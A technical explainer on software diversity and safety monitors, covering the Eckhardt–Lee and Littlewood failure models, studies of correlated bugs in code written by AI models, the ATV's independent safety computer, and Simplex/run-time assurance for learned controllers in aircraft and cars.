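Suppose θ is 0.01 on a tenth of inputs and zero on the rest. A single version then fails on 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of inputs, or 1 in 1,000. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail on 0.001² of inputs, or 1 in a million. The true rate is 0.1 × 0.01² = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000, which is ten times as high. The difference of 9 in a million is the variance of θ.

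If the first version has just failed, the input must belong to the difficult tenth, where the second version fails with probability 0.01 instead of 0.001. The factor of ten comes entirely from the size of the difficult region. If only a hundredth of the inputs were difficult, and all equally so, the joint failure rate would be 100 times what independence predicts. In the example with the difficult tenth, adding the second version still makes failures 100 times rarer than with one version.

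A second version can help much less. Littlewood and colleagues work through a case in which a few rare inputs cause 60% or 70% of versions to fail. One version fails with probability 0.0058, and two fail together with probability 0.0037, compared with 0.00003 if their failures were independent. The second version therefore prevents little more than a third of the failures.

The model also fits the 1986 data. By the counts in the table, an average pair failed together 13 times in a million. Independent failures would account for only 0.4 of these, and the remaining 97% corresponds to the variance.

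Adding versions to a vote does not always help. On an input where θ is 0.6, most programmers get it wrong, and a majority of three is wrong with probability 0.648. Adding more versions makes a wrong majority even more likely. Where θ is below one half, extra versions do help, but more slowly than they would if versions failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee chose a distribution of difficulty that they thought reasonable, with an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000. The system needed 17 versions to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, compared with five if failures were independent.

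The theory explains the dependence, but an engineer can't use it alone to work out how large the dependence is in a new system. Estimating θ for even one input would take many independently written programs. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that a failure rate of one in a thousand for each program doesn't justify claiming one in a million for the pair, and that the pair has to be tested as a pair. By their formula, being 99% confident that a failure rate is below one in a thousand takes about 4,600 demands without a failure, and being as confident that it is below one in a million takes about 4.6 million.

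### Making the programs differ on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all versions come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let a project manager impose different methods on the teams, such as different languages or testing techniques. Method A then has its own difficulty function, θ_A, and method B has θ_B. On a fixed input both versions fail with probability θ_A(*x*) × θ_B(*x*), and averaging over inputs gives:

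joint failure rate = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance replaces the variance. It is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the two versions fail together less often than independent versions would.

In the earlier example, suppose each method fails with probability 0.01 on a tenth of inputs, but not necessarily the same tenth. If the difficult regions coincide, the versions fail together at a rate of 1 in 100,000, as before. If a tenth of each region overlaps, the rate is 1 in a million, as independence predicts. If the regions do not overlap, the versions never fail together. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* shows that forced diversity can, in theory, also make joint failures of redundant hardware rarer than independence predicts.

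This makes the advice that a monitor should be "different" more precise. A second team or a new language helps only if it changes which inputs are difficult. If both teams have to solve the same geometric problem, they may find the same cases hard in any language. A specialist monitor solves a different problem, so there is more reason to expect its hard cases to differ, though the model doesn't guarantee it.

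Identical copies of a program can sometimes fail separately if their circumstances differ. Littlewood and colleagues report that in Tandem's fault-tolerant computers, two loosely coupled copies of the same software tolerated 82% of software failures. The copies were in slightly different states, so faults that need a rare combination of conditions often affected only one of them. Paul Ammann and Knight tried a similar approach with the 1986 programs, rerunning them with slightly altered data whenever one failed. Depending on the fault, the chance of a second failure ranged from 0 to 99%.

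Deliberate diversity also has a drawback that the formulas omit. Boeing decided against separate software versions for its 777 because they would have restricted communication between the software and system engineers, communication that guards against mistakes in the requirements.

### Checks inside a program compared with voting

A check tests a program against a rule that a correct program should satisfy, so it doesn't need the second complete program that voting requires. Leveson, Cha, Knight and Shimeall (1990) compared the two approaches on an aerospace application in *The use of self checks and voting in software error detection*. They asked 24 programmers, working separately, to write checks from the requirements alone. Each programmer then received an existing program that met those requirements and added checks after reading its code.

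The checks revealed faults that voting among 28 versions on a million random inputs had missed. Leveson and colleagues attributed this to the fact that a check can inspect values in the middle of a calculation, while a voter compares only final results. For example, if the function that returned whatever was in memory happened to return the right value, the output would be right and the voter would detect nothing, but a check that the program had set the value could still catch the fault.

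Voting worked better on unanticipated mistakes that only one program contained. It could catch a wrong array index in one program without a rule about array indexes, because the other versions would give a different answer. Voting failed on misconceptions that programs shared, which a correct rule about the result could have caught.

Writing good checks proved difficult, and the programmers differed greatly in how well they did it. Some checks would have caught an error had they been in the right place, and many raised false alarms. Checks based only on the specification were less effective than those checks combined with checks written after reading the code. This complicates the usual advice to keep a monitor's author away from the actor's program. Isolation makes the author less likely to copy a wrong assumption, but it also keeps the author from seeing where that program is likely to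 go wrong.

### Programs written by AI models

The main practical objection to N-version programming was the price of writing the extra programs, and AI models have largely removed that objection. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with the original specification. They used 23 models through five coding tools, including Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Gemini, and asked each model for three versions, one each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

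Twenty-seven of the 48 AI programs never failed, a higher proportion than among the students' programs. But at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, when 115 would be expected if failures were independent. The excess looks smaller than in 1986. However, each input counts once whether two programs fail on it or eighteen, and the AI programs often failed in large groups. At least two of the 13 Pascal programs failed together on 419 inputs, when about three would be expected under independence. The Python and Rust programs also had 419 such inputs each.

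Most of these failures came from one geometric mistake. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 8, a program with this mistake wrongly concludes that the points do not fit. The mistake occurred in all three languages and with several of the coding tools.

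Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits a smaller group of failures, in which the specification didn't say how to measure an angle. It fits the circle mistake less well, because the question of whether points lie within a circle is clear enough. The models seem to have used a familiar formula that was wrong for the task, much as the students did with cosines.

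Voting in groups of three still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs across all 17,296 possible trios, and 68% of trios never failed. More than half of the individual failures came from one poor program, which failed 10,469 times, but two better programs could usually outvote it. Voting was less effective against the circle mistake. The published totals are consistent with about 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 inputs. A random trio would contain at least two of these programs 31% of the time, and 31% of 419 is about 131, the observed average. A random group of five would still have a faulty majority about 27% of the time.

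The AI programs failed less often on average than the students' programs (387 times against 702), but an average trio of them failed more often (131 times against 37). Programs that are more reliable individually can therefore be less reliable as a group. One task and one dominant mistake are not enough to show that AI models are generally less diverse than students.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) covered a wider range of tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They gave 224 programming-contest problems to twelve models, in five languages and with three styles of prompt, and discarded programs that failed three basic tests. They then calculated how often each pair of programs should fail the same tests by chance. On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs failed the same tests significantly more often than that, and on edge cases,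 such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, 72% did.

Changing the model made the most difference. Nogueira and colleagues measured how much of the gain expected from independent failures a vote among three actually delivered:

| What the three programs had in common | Same | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% |

Asking the same model for three attempts therefore loses most of the possible benefit, and telling it to be unconventional hardly changes this. The choice of a second model also matters. The pair whose failures overlapped least, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59% of the possible gain in votes among three and 69% in votes among five. But the most reliable pair scored 0.97 on the study's reliability measure, while GPT-OSS alone scored 0.98, so a weaker second model's bad votes can outweigh the benefit of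 its diversity.

Programs that failed in different ways could also share the same mistake. Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 of the faulty programs. For one problem, about how values connect on a grid, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them had the same flaw. They used totals such as the grid's dimensions and ignored how the values were arranged. A builder who looked only at the test results might have thought the programs were diverse.

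The study excluded the largest models, partly because of cost, and selected problems that were neither too easy nor too hard for the models that had attempted them. Its percentages therefore don't predict how often current systems fail. Its baseline also assumes that all tests of the same type are equally difficult, which Nogueira and colleagues list as a limitation. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, unequal difficulty causes independently written programs to fail together, so the overlap does not prove that the models copied one another or learned from the same examples. The cause makes little difference when choosing a backup, because the second program is still most likely to fail when the first one does.

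## The Automated Transfer Vehicle's separate safety computer

ESA gave its Automated Transfer Vehicle (ATV) a second program with a different, much smaller job than the first. The ATV was an uncrewed cargo ship that carried supplies to the International Space Station and docked automatically. Five ATVs flew over six years from 2008 and delivered more than 31,500 kg, according to ESA's *Europe's supply spacecraft ATV making of* (2018).

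Each ATV weighed about 20 tonnes, enough to damage the station severely in a collision, and nobody could steer it by remote control. ESA's *Safety and autonomy make the ATV unique* (2005) contrasts it with Russia's Soyuz, which a crew can steer by hand from on board if the automatic approach goes wrong, and the uncrewed Progress, which a crew can steer remotely. ESA therefore required the ATV to be able to dock after any one failure and to stay harmless to the station after any two. The car headlamp likewise has to fail operational first and fail safe second.

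### The layers

The main computer consisted of three identical units that ran the same software and monitored each other. It flew the ship and handled most equipment failures by switching to spares. Beskow, in *The ESA Automated Transfer Vehicle*, describes one such case on the fourth ship. A pressure sensor failed during the first burn towards the station and disabled a complete chain of thrusters, but the ship finished its approach with a different set.

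Three copies could not catch a mistake they shared, so a second layer, called Flight Control Monitoring, checked the trajectory by other means. De Pasquale explains in *Atv Jules Verne* how it differed from the main program. Far from the station, both relied on satellite navigation, but the main program worked from the receivers' raw measurements, while the monitoring program combined their finished position fixes with accelerometer readings. In the last 250 metres, the main program used a videometer, a laser instrument that analysed the pattern of light spots returned by reflectors on the station. The monitoring program used a telegoniometer, which measured distance and direction with laser pulses of another wavelength.

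This second layer ran partly on the same hardware as the first. In ESA's *ATV* (2010), the astronaut Jean-François Clervoy gives this as the reason for a third layer, the Monitoring and Safing Unit (MSU). He compares the main computer to a captain, the trajectory checks to a co-pilot, and the MSU to a flying instructor who sits behind them and watches both.

| Layer | Basis for its judgement | Response |
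|---|---|---|
| Main computer | Comparison of three identical units; checks on equipment | Switch to spare equipment and continue |
| Flight Control Monitoring | A second estimate of the trajectory, partly on the same hardware | "Escape" burn |
| MSU | Its own computers, software and sensors | Collision Avoidance Manoeuvre |
| Controllers in Toulouse | Data sent by the ship | Withhold permission to proceed, or send the ship away |
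| Station crew | A video camera and a Russian radar | Hold, retreat, escape or abort |

The crew's "escape" and "abort" buttons had the same effect, but "abort" used the independent software and hardware. ESA could meet its safety requirement without the crew, but kept a role for them in case its safety analysis had missed something.

### Sensors, power and thrusters of its own

ESA's *New state of the art software will safeguard ATV rendezvous* (2006) lists separate computers, software, batteries, trajectory sensors and thrusters for the safety system, and quotes Clervoy's description of "a satellite inside a satellite". Separate software alone would not have been enough. If the MSU and the main computer had shared sensors, one wrong measurement could have caused errors in both. If they had shared batteries, one power failure could have stopped both. And if the MSU's commands had to pass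 through the equipment that had failed, it could have detected a dangerous approach but not prevented it.

Clervoy names propellant as the only thing the two systems shared, and in the later account adds the ship's structure. A propellant leak could therefore have disabled both. They presumably shared the solar panels as well, since the MSU relied on them for power after moving the ship away. The thrusters may also have been less separate than Clervoy suggests, because ESA's *ATV Service Module* says that four control units connected to the main computers operated every valve and thruster. However, a test in orbit showed that the MSU could fire its thrusters with the normal control system shut down.

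The MSU contained two more identical computers. One was active, and the other monitored it and was ready to take over. ESA thus used identical computers within a layer mainly to guard against hardware failure, and different designs between layers mainly to guard against a shared mistake.

### From the approach corridor to the Sun

The ship began its automatic approach about 39 km behind the station and 5 km below it. It paused at planned points, including one at 3.5 km and another at 250 metres, and needed permission from Toulouse to go on. The last stage took about half an hour. During it the ship had to stay inside an imaginary funnel that narrowed towards the docking port, and to keep to a set closing speed, as ESA's *Final approach of ATV towards ISS* (2006) illustrates. The MSU's part went as follows:

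1. It continuously compared the ship's position, speed and angle of approach with values stored before the flight. It also monitored the main computer's performance.
2. It intervened if the main computer failed or if the ship's movements endangered the station. Controllers or the crew could also trigger it.
3. It isolated the main system, so that a faulty main computer could not go on steering.
4. One of its two computers commanded the Collision Avoidance Manoeuvre, and the other disabled itself so that the two could not interfere.
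5. After the burn it pointed the ship at the Sun, which kept the solar panels supplied with light. The ship stayed in this minimal "survival" mode until controllers restored normal operation.

The burn slowed the ship in its orbit. A ship that brakes just behind the station first backs away from it, then drops into a lower orbit, where it travels faster and passes underneath. In the 2008 test described below, controllers measured a change in speed of 5.5 metres per second. If that change were instantaneous, the ship would pass nearly 7 km below the station about 18 minutes later without further steering, according to the standard equations for two nearby objects in orbit.

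### The demonstration of March 2008

The first ship, Jules Verne, left Kourou on 9 March 2008. ESA and its partners had agreed to test every safety function before flying close enough to the station to depend on it. On 13 March the MSU briefly fired its thrusters, changing the ship's speed very slightly. The full manoeuvre followed the next morning.

Clark (2008), in *European space freighter checks avoidance feature*, reports that the ship was then more than 10,000 miles behind the station, so controllers made it retreat from an imaginary point instead. At 08:57 Central European Time they sent the "red button" command. The normal control system shut down and the MSU took over, with no other computer to back it up. ESA's *Jules Verne demonstrates flawless Collision Avoidance Manoeuvre* (2008) describes a 200-second burn over northern Africa, watched by some 60 controllers who knew that a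 problem in survival mode could have made the ship very hard to recover. According to De Pasquale, the ship turned and steadied itself in under 75 seconds, close to the average in simulations. The main computer was back in control by 10:35.

Because the command came from the ground, the test covered the steps that follow detection but not detection itself. The evidence on detection is indirect. In two rehearsals at the end of March, the second to within 11 metres of the station, engineers compared the ship's main navigation with several independent estimates, including the MSU's. They found that the main navigation performed as expected. Jules Verne docked on 3 April. No ship ever flew a deliberately bad approach to test whether the MSU would stop it, and the station's partners probably would not have agreed to one.

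The manoeuvre seems never to have been needed afterwards. De Pasquale calls the first docking flawless, ESA's *Doing what ATV does best* (2014) says that the fifth ship docked with no need for any intervention, and ArianeGroup's *Ariane 5* says that all four later ships carried out their missions perfectly. The fourth ship's lost thruster chain was a real failure, but the main system coped with it. (The fifth ship did move the whole station out of the path of some debris, but that was a planned use of a docked ship's engines and had nothing to do with the MSU.)

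The five successful dockings provide little evidence about the main computer and even less about its monitor. Even if each approach had a 45% chance of needing the manoeuvre, five in a row without it would happen about one time in 20. The case for the MSU therefore had to rest on how its engineers built and checked it.

### Fifteen thousand lines

The ship's computers held about a million lines of code, roughly half of it in the main computer. The MSU had 15,000 lines, about 3% as many as the main computer. Klaus Ludwig, ESA's software manager for the programme, said in 2006 that the MSU's software was "small on purpose", because a smaller program can be tested better.

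ESA graded software for human spaceflight from D up to A. Category D covered ground programs with no direct effect on the mission, and Category A, which had the strictest rules, covered programs that were the last resort for saving the crew. The MSU was the only computer on board with Category A software, and ESA had never applied the category before.

About a dozen specialists from ESA and the manufacturer, EADS Space Transportation, worked on the safety computer's software from 2001 until it qualified in March 2006. They made it run in fixed steps of 100 milliseconds, using one consistent set of data in each, so that the same inputs would always produce the same result. They tested all of it on a computer like the one that would fly. A Danish firm, Rovsing, separately reviewed and tested the code from the start of development, and ran tests meant only to break the riskiest parts. All this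 would have been much harder to do for half a million lines of code.

### Why a small safety task can be argued about differently

The small size also permits an argument that does not work for two large programs. The Knight–Leveson experiment showed that engineers can't simply multiply the failure rates of two ordinary programs. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, avoid this problem by considering the probability that the second program contains any fault that could ever cause a dangerous failure, instead of how often it fails.

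Littlewood and Rushby started from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has a software protection system of about 100,000 lines and a much simpler hard-wired one. Either can shut the reactor down. They call a channel *perfect* if it would never fail dangerously however long it ran. Someone might plausibly claim this for the hard-wired system, but not for the software one.

Let *p* be the probability that the actor fails on a *demand*, an occasion when the system has to respond safely. Let *q* be the probability that the monitor is imperfect. The argument then takes four steps:

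1. The system fails on a demand only if both channels fail.
2. A perfect monitor never fails, so the system can fail only if the actor fails and the monitor is imperfect.
3. Assume the worst about an imperfect monitor, namely that it fails every time the actor does. The chance of a joint failure is then at most the chance that the actor fails and the monitor is imperfect.
4. The monitor either contains a fault or doesn't, whichever demand arrives. If *p* and *q* are known, a failure of the actor on one demand gives no information about whether the monitor is perfect. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied, and the chance that both channels fail is at most *p* × *q*.

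If the actor fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the monitor contains a fault, the bound is 1 in 100,000. Multiplying the two figures is valid because step 3 already allows for the worst possible overlap between the two channels' failures. It would not be valid if the monitor were known to fail on 1 demand in 100, because those failures might include every demand on which the actor fails, and the pair would then be no better than the actor alone.

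The result is an average across possible monitors. If 100 equally careful projects each built a monitor, and 99 were perfect and one was useless, 99 of the systems would never suffer a joint failure and the other would fail on 1 demand in 1,000. The average would be 1 in 100,000. But a fleet that carries the same program on every ship has either a perfect monitor or a useless one, and its owners don't know which. The 1 in 100,000 therefore partly expresses confidence in the design, and a long run of flights would not show failures at that rate.

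### What the bound assumes

The argument holds only if the two channels are almost entirely separate, and it doesn't cover hardware failures, which need a separate calculation. It also depends on the engineers having defined "dangerous" correctly, because a monitor can work perfectly and still enforce the wrong limit.

Nobody knows *p* or *q* exactly, and an assessor's estimates of them may be linked. If the actor fails a test in a way that suggests its builders misunderstood the requirements, the assessor may doubt the monitor as well. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term *C*, the probability of some cause that defeats both channels at once. The bound becomes *C* + (1 − *C*) × *p* × *q*.

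They suggest 1 in 100,000 for *C*, which is also the lowest figure that British nuclear guidance recommends claiming for common causes. In the worked case, this doubles the total to about 2 in 100,000. It also means the total can't fall below 1 in 100,000. If *p* and *q* both improved to 1 in 10,000, their product would fall to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be just over 1 in 100,000. For a ship like the ATV, *C* would have to cover the shared propellant and any mistake in the stored description of a safe approach, and spending more on either program would not reduce those risks.

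### Where the second number comes from

Testers can estimate *p* by running the actor on realistic demands and counting failures, which Littlewood and Rushby consider feasible down to about 1 in 10,000. Testers can't estimate *q* this way, because a monitor with one rare fault would probably pass a thousand tests without a failure, just as a perfect monitor would. If a test at the final assessment does reveal a failure, the monitor can no longer be claimed to be perfect, and Littlewood and Rushby say the whole channel has to be replaced.

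The probability therefore has to be judged from how simple the program is, what has been proved about it and how thoroughly people have examined it. Littlewood and Rushby think that figures between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 are credible for well-analysed software, and their example uses 1 in 100 as a very cautious value. They also admit that nobody had experience of assessing such probabilities. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach to a monitor that is only "quasi-perfect" in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*.

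The judgement is hard even for a small program with strict rules and independent reviewers, such as the MSU. *Space Software Validation Using Abstract Interpretation* (Bouissou, Conquet and colleagues, 2009) reports that the MSU's navigation algorithm contained a numerical instability, a flaw that lets small rounding errors grow. Engineers had checked the algorithm on a development computer whose arithmetic had a different precision from the flight computer's, so they found the fault only in the last stage of validation.

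The project had also planned to use *static analysis*, in which a tool examines code without running it and tries to prove that certain errors can't occur. It dropped the plan because the tool available then raised too many false alarms about decimal arithmetic. Bouissou and colleagues later tried two newer tools on C versions of the MSU software. After some adjustments, one of them produced no false alarms, where the older tool had left several hundred, and it found several real bugs. Those bugs are not evidence of faults in the software that flew, which was a separate version written in Ada. The C versions had not been through the usual quality control.

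None of this gives a value for *q*. One could reasonably take the late discovery as a sign that validation worked or that other faults might have slipped through. But the monitor can be worth having without being almost certainly perfect. At *q* = 1 in 10, the bound in the worked case is still 1 in 10,000 before accounting for common causes, ten times better than the actor alone.

### False alarms

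Littlewood and Rushby treat needless interventions as a separate kind of failure with its own probability of imperfection. When a monitor stands over an actor that works continuously, as on the ATV, only the monitor can cause them. Leaving aside shared equipment, their rate is at most the rate at which an imperfect monitor would raise false alarms, multiplied by the probability that it is imperfect in this respect. Each kind of failure is then weighted by its cost:

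risk = (cost of a missed failure × its rate) + (cost of a false alarm × its rate)

The monitor can miss a failure only if the actor fails first, which is rare, so even a monitor with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect greatly reduces that risk. But a false alarm can happen at any moment, and the MSU ran about 18,000 steps of 100 milliseconds each in the last half hour of an ATV approach. If false alarms have serious consequences, Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the probability of imperfection may have to be as low as 1 in a million. They relax this to about 1 in 1,000 if extensive tests show that even an imperfect monitor would seldom raise a false alarm.

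The paper's two examples from aviation concern monitors that were specified to check the wrong thing. On American Airlines Flight 903 in May 1997, an Airbus A300 stalled repeatedly and rolled violently. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, and triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. The roll was real, but the monitor had done what its specification required, so a smaller *q* would not have helped.

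The other case shows what can happen when designers try too hard to avoid false alarms. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The control computer's commands were not reaching the pumps. A separate unit could detect low fuel, but the warning system ignored it unless both control computers had failed, probably because the computers had better data and the unit might raise needless warnings. Littlewood and Rushby would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks. This would have revealed the problem much earlier, and the distribution is unlikely to look wrong on a normal flight.

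By that standard, the MSU's checks were well chosen. A ship that is outside its corridor or closing too fast is dangerous whatever the cause, so the MSU did not need to identify which part had failed. The ships also flew with plenty of margin. In the second rehearsal, 12 metres from the port, Jules Verne was less than 10 cm off the centre line and closing at under 7 cm per second.

### Why backing away was enough

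The MSU could not have completed a docking. Bouissou and colleagues describe its software as navigation and control without guidance, meaning that it could estimate where the ship was and hold it steady but could not plan a route to the port. It also could not diagnose the main computer's fault or continue the task as a simpler controller. After it intervened, people needed a couple of hours to bring the ship out of survival mode before anyone could consider another attempt.

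ESA could accept this because a failed docking was mostly an inconvenience. Nobody was on board, and the station did not need the cargo that day. The target reliability for docking was 0.99, which allows for one failure in 100. Most importantly, a single burn could move the ship away from the station into empty space, where it could wait safely in sunlight with almost everything switched off. The Ariane 5 that lost both its inertial units had no such option, and neither does an airliner in cruise.

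Even the ATV could no longer simply back away once the docking mechanism had caught it. Engineers had to design a special departure for the case in which the mechanism caught the ship but could not lock.

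## Simple checkers for learned controllers in aircraft and cars

The ATV could protect the station with a single burn and then wait in sunlight. An aircraft has to keep flying, and a car at speed needs room to stop, so a monitor for either must intervene early enough for something else to take control safely. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a 2001 article by Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, describes a general way to do this, called *Simplex*. The idea has become more important as engineers try to steer vehicles with neural networks, which learn their behaviour from examples. Engineers normally check aircraft software by tracing it back to written requirements, but nobody can do this with the numbers inside a neural network.

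### A complex actor and a simple backup

A Simplex system has two controllers and a checker. The complex controller is the actor and does the job well, but engineers can't verify it. The simple controller is a backup that performs less well, but engineers can verify it. The checker is a specialist monitor that decides which controller is in control. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008), a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes the aim as keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

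*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have a slow program that they have proved always sorts correctly, and a fast one too complicated to verify. They let the fast program rearrange the list but not add, delete or change any item. When it finishes, a checker reads through the list once to confirm that it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program overruns a time limit, the slow program sorts the list instead. The answer is always right, even if the fast program has bugs, because checking a list is much easier than sorting one.

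Steering commands are harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether 3 degrees left is the correct command. Sha therefore has the checker test only whether the simple controller could still keep the machine safe after the machine obeyed the command. The checker rejects any command that might fail this test and accepts all others. The actor may still waste fuel or take a poor route, since the checker only prevents danger.

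Sha's example from aviation is the Boeing 777. Its normal control program was new and sophisticated, and its backup was based on the control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal program was supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the backup could handle.

Sha also argued that a simple backup is a better use of money than several complex programs. Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on the 2001 article, gives the model behind this argument. A program's chance of completing a mission without failing is *e*^(−*C*/*E*), where *C* is its complexity and *E* is the effort spent on it. Take a task with a complexity of 1, a total effort of 10, and programs that fail independently:

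| How the team divides its effort | Chance of a mission without failure |
|---|---|
| One complex program | 90.5% |
| Three complex programs and a majority vote | 83.3% |
| One complex program and a backup a tenth as complex, with a perfect checker | 99.6% |

The vote does worse than the single program because each of the three versions gets only a third of the effort, but it does better once total effort exceeds about 22. The simple backup stays ahead of both, though the model assumes a perfect checker that takes no effort, which favors the backup. Sha acknowledged that neither independent failures nor a perfect check is easy to achieve in practice.

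### The recoverable region

The *state* of a machine is the quantities that describe it at a given moment, such as its position, speed and direction. Some states are unacceptable, such as being off the runway. The *recoverable region* is the set of states from which the simple controller can take over and keep the machine within its limits from then on. Foo lists three conditions for this region. The system must be able to remove the faulty controller before the machine breaks a limit, the simple controller must be able to control the machine after the switch, and the machine must then stay within its limits and settle at its target.

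The region from which a controller can keep the system safe is smaller than the set of acceptable states. A car one metre from a wall and heading towards it at 20 m/s hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

For machines that respond in a roughly linear way, engineers can calculate a recoverable region with a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that behaves like stored energy. The function has the form *V*(*x*) = *x*ᵀ*Px*, where *x* is the machine's state measured from its target. Engineers choose the matrix *P* so that *V* always falls while the simple controller operates the machine. The states for which *V*(*x*) is at most 1 form an ellipsoid. Because *V* can only fall, a machine that starts inside the ellipsoid stays inside and settles at its target. An optimisation program finds the largest ellipsoid that fits within the machine's limits.

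The switching rule then has four steps:

1. The actor proposes a command.
2. The checker predicts the state the machine will have reached by the next check if it obeys.
3. If that state is in the recoverable region, the machine obeys.
4. If not, the simple controller takes over. It can still recover, because the checker accepted the previous command only after confirming that the machine would now be in the region.

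An ellipsoid is convenient but conservative, since it leaves out the corners of the space it fits into. The largest circle inside a square covers 79% of the square, but the largest ball inside a ten-dimensional cube fills only about 0.25% of the cube. Some of the states outside the ellipsoid may be recoverable, and the checker will interrupt the actor there unnecessarily. How much this matters in practice depends on how often the machine enters those states, and a well-controlled machine spends most of its time near the middle.

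A checker can switch to the backup controller too late if its model of the machine is wrong, even when its code has no errors. For example, ice on a wing or a damaged actuator changes how an aircraft responds. This may shrink the range of states from which the backup can recover, while the checker continues to use the old range.

### A braking example

Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The simple controller does nothing except brake at 5 m/s², and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, during which the car continues at constant speed. The distance it needs is:

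*d* = *v* × delay + *v*² / (2 × braking) = 20 × 0.2 + 20² / (2 × 5) = 4 + 40 = 44 metres

The checker must therefore act with at least 44 metres left. If it checks every 0.1 seconds, it must also account for how far the car will travel before the next check. If the obstacle is 46.5 metres away, a command to hold speed would leave 44.5 metres at the next check, so the checker allows it. A command to accelerate at 2 m/s² would leave 44.49 metres, but the car would then be travelling at 20.2 m/s and need 44.84 metres, so the checker rejects the command and brakes.

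The 44-metre distance also applies only to a dry road. If a wet road limits braking to 3 m/s², the car needs 70.7 metres to stop, and a checker that waits until the obstacle is 44 metres away will let the car hit it at about 12.6 m/s. If the designers set the limit for wet roads, the checker will intervene nearly 27 metres too early on dry ones.

Errors in the sensor lead to a similar choice. Suppose its distance readings have a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 metres, and a careful actor usually starts to brake 50 metres from an obstacle. Taking one reading at 44 metres, the last chance to stop, and one at 50 metres, where the actor is still behaving safely, gives these results:

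| Checker acts when the reading is below | Dangerous approaches missed | Safe approaches interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| 44 m | 50% | 0.1% |
| 46 m | 16% | 2.3% |
| 48 m | 2.3% | 16% |
| 50 m | 0.1% | 50% |

Each extra metre of margin catches more dangerous approaches but also causes more false alarms. Safe approaches are far more common than dangerous ones, so even the 2.3% false-alarm rate in the second row could mean hundreds of needless stops for each necessary one. A better sensor reduces both missed dangers and false alarms. If the sensor's error has a standard deviation of 1 metre and the limit is 47 metres, the checker misses about 0.1% of dangerous approaches and interrupts about 0.1% of safe ones.

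A checker that misses in this table can still make the crash less severe. If it acts 4 metres too late, the car hits the obstacle at 6.3 m/s instead of 20 m/s.

### The aviation standard

Aviation engineers call this approach *run-time assurance*, because the evidence of safety comes partly from checks made while the system runs. ASTM, an American standards organisation, sets out requirements for it in *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), numbered F3269-21. ASTM first approved the standard in 2017, and the 2021 revision is still current and appears in its 2026 volume of aircraft standards. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who include staff from Boeing, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the German Aerospace Center, explain the thinking behind the revision.

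The standard applies to any "complex function" that nobody has developed to normal aerospace rules, whether it is a neural network or a part bought from a car supplier. Around it go four components that do meet those rules:

- an input manager, which checks incoming data before the other components use it
- a safety monitor
- one or more recovery functions
- a switch, which passes on exactly one set of commands at a time

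The designer sets two limits. The outer limit is the boundary of safe operation, and the system has failed if it crosses it. When the system reaches the inner limit, the monitor starts a recovery function. In the braking example, the outer limit is the obstacle and the inner limit is 44 metres from it, plus any margin. The system must have time between the two limits for the whole recovery, from the first sensor reading to the end of the manoeuvre, and ASTM requires the designer to calculate that time. The limits may change with conditions, such as whether the road is wet or dry, but ASTM warns that changing limits can be imprecise and may need their own margin.

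ASTM uses "coverage" to mean a set of operating conditions, not a share of failures. A system is covered only in conditions where at least one monitor can detect a problem and at least one recovery function can handle it. If the monitors work in 90% of conditions and the recovery functions in 80%, the system might be covered in as little as 70%. The designer must ensure that the aircraft relies on run-time assurance only in covered conditions.

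False alarms get less attention. ASTM recommends setting an acceptable false-alarm rate but leaves the figure to each aircraft's designers. It also advises against "chattering", in which control passes rapidly back and forth, and against using a monitor to excuse a badly designed actor. A poor actor makes the monitor intervene constantly, and every intervention is another chance for the recovery to go wrong.

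This design is commercially attractive because the safety case depends on components other than the complex function, so a company could improve that function after certification with fewer new approvals. Those other components are usually smaller, which also makes it easier to argue that they contain no dangerous faults, as Littlewood and Rushby did for small monitors.

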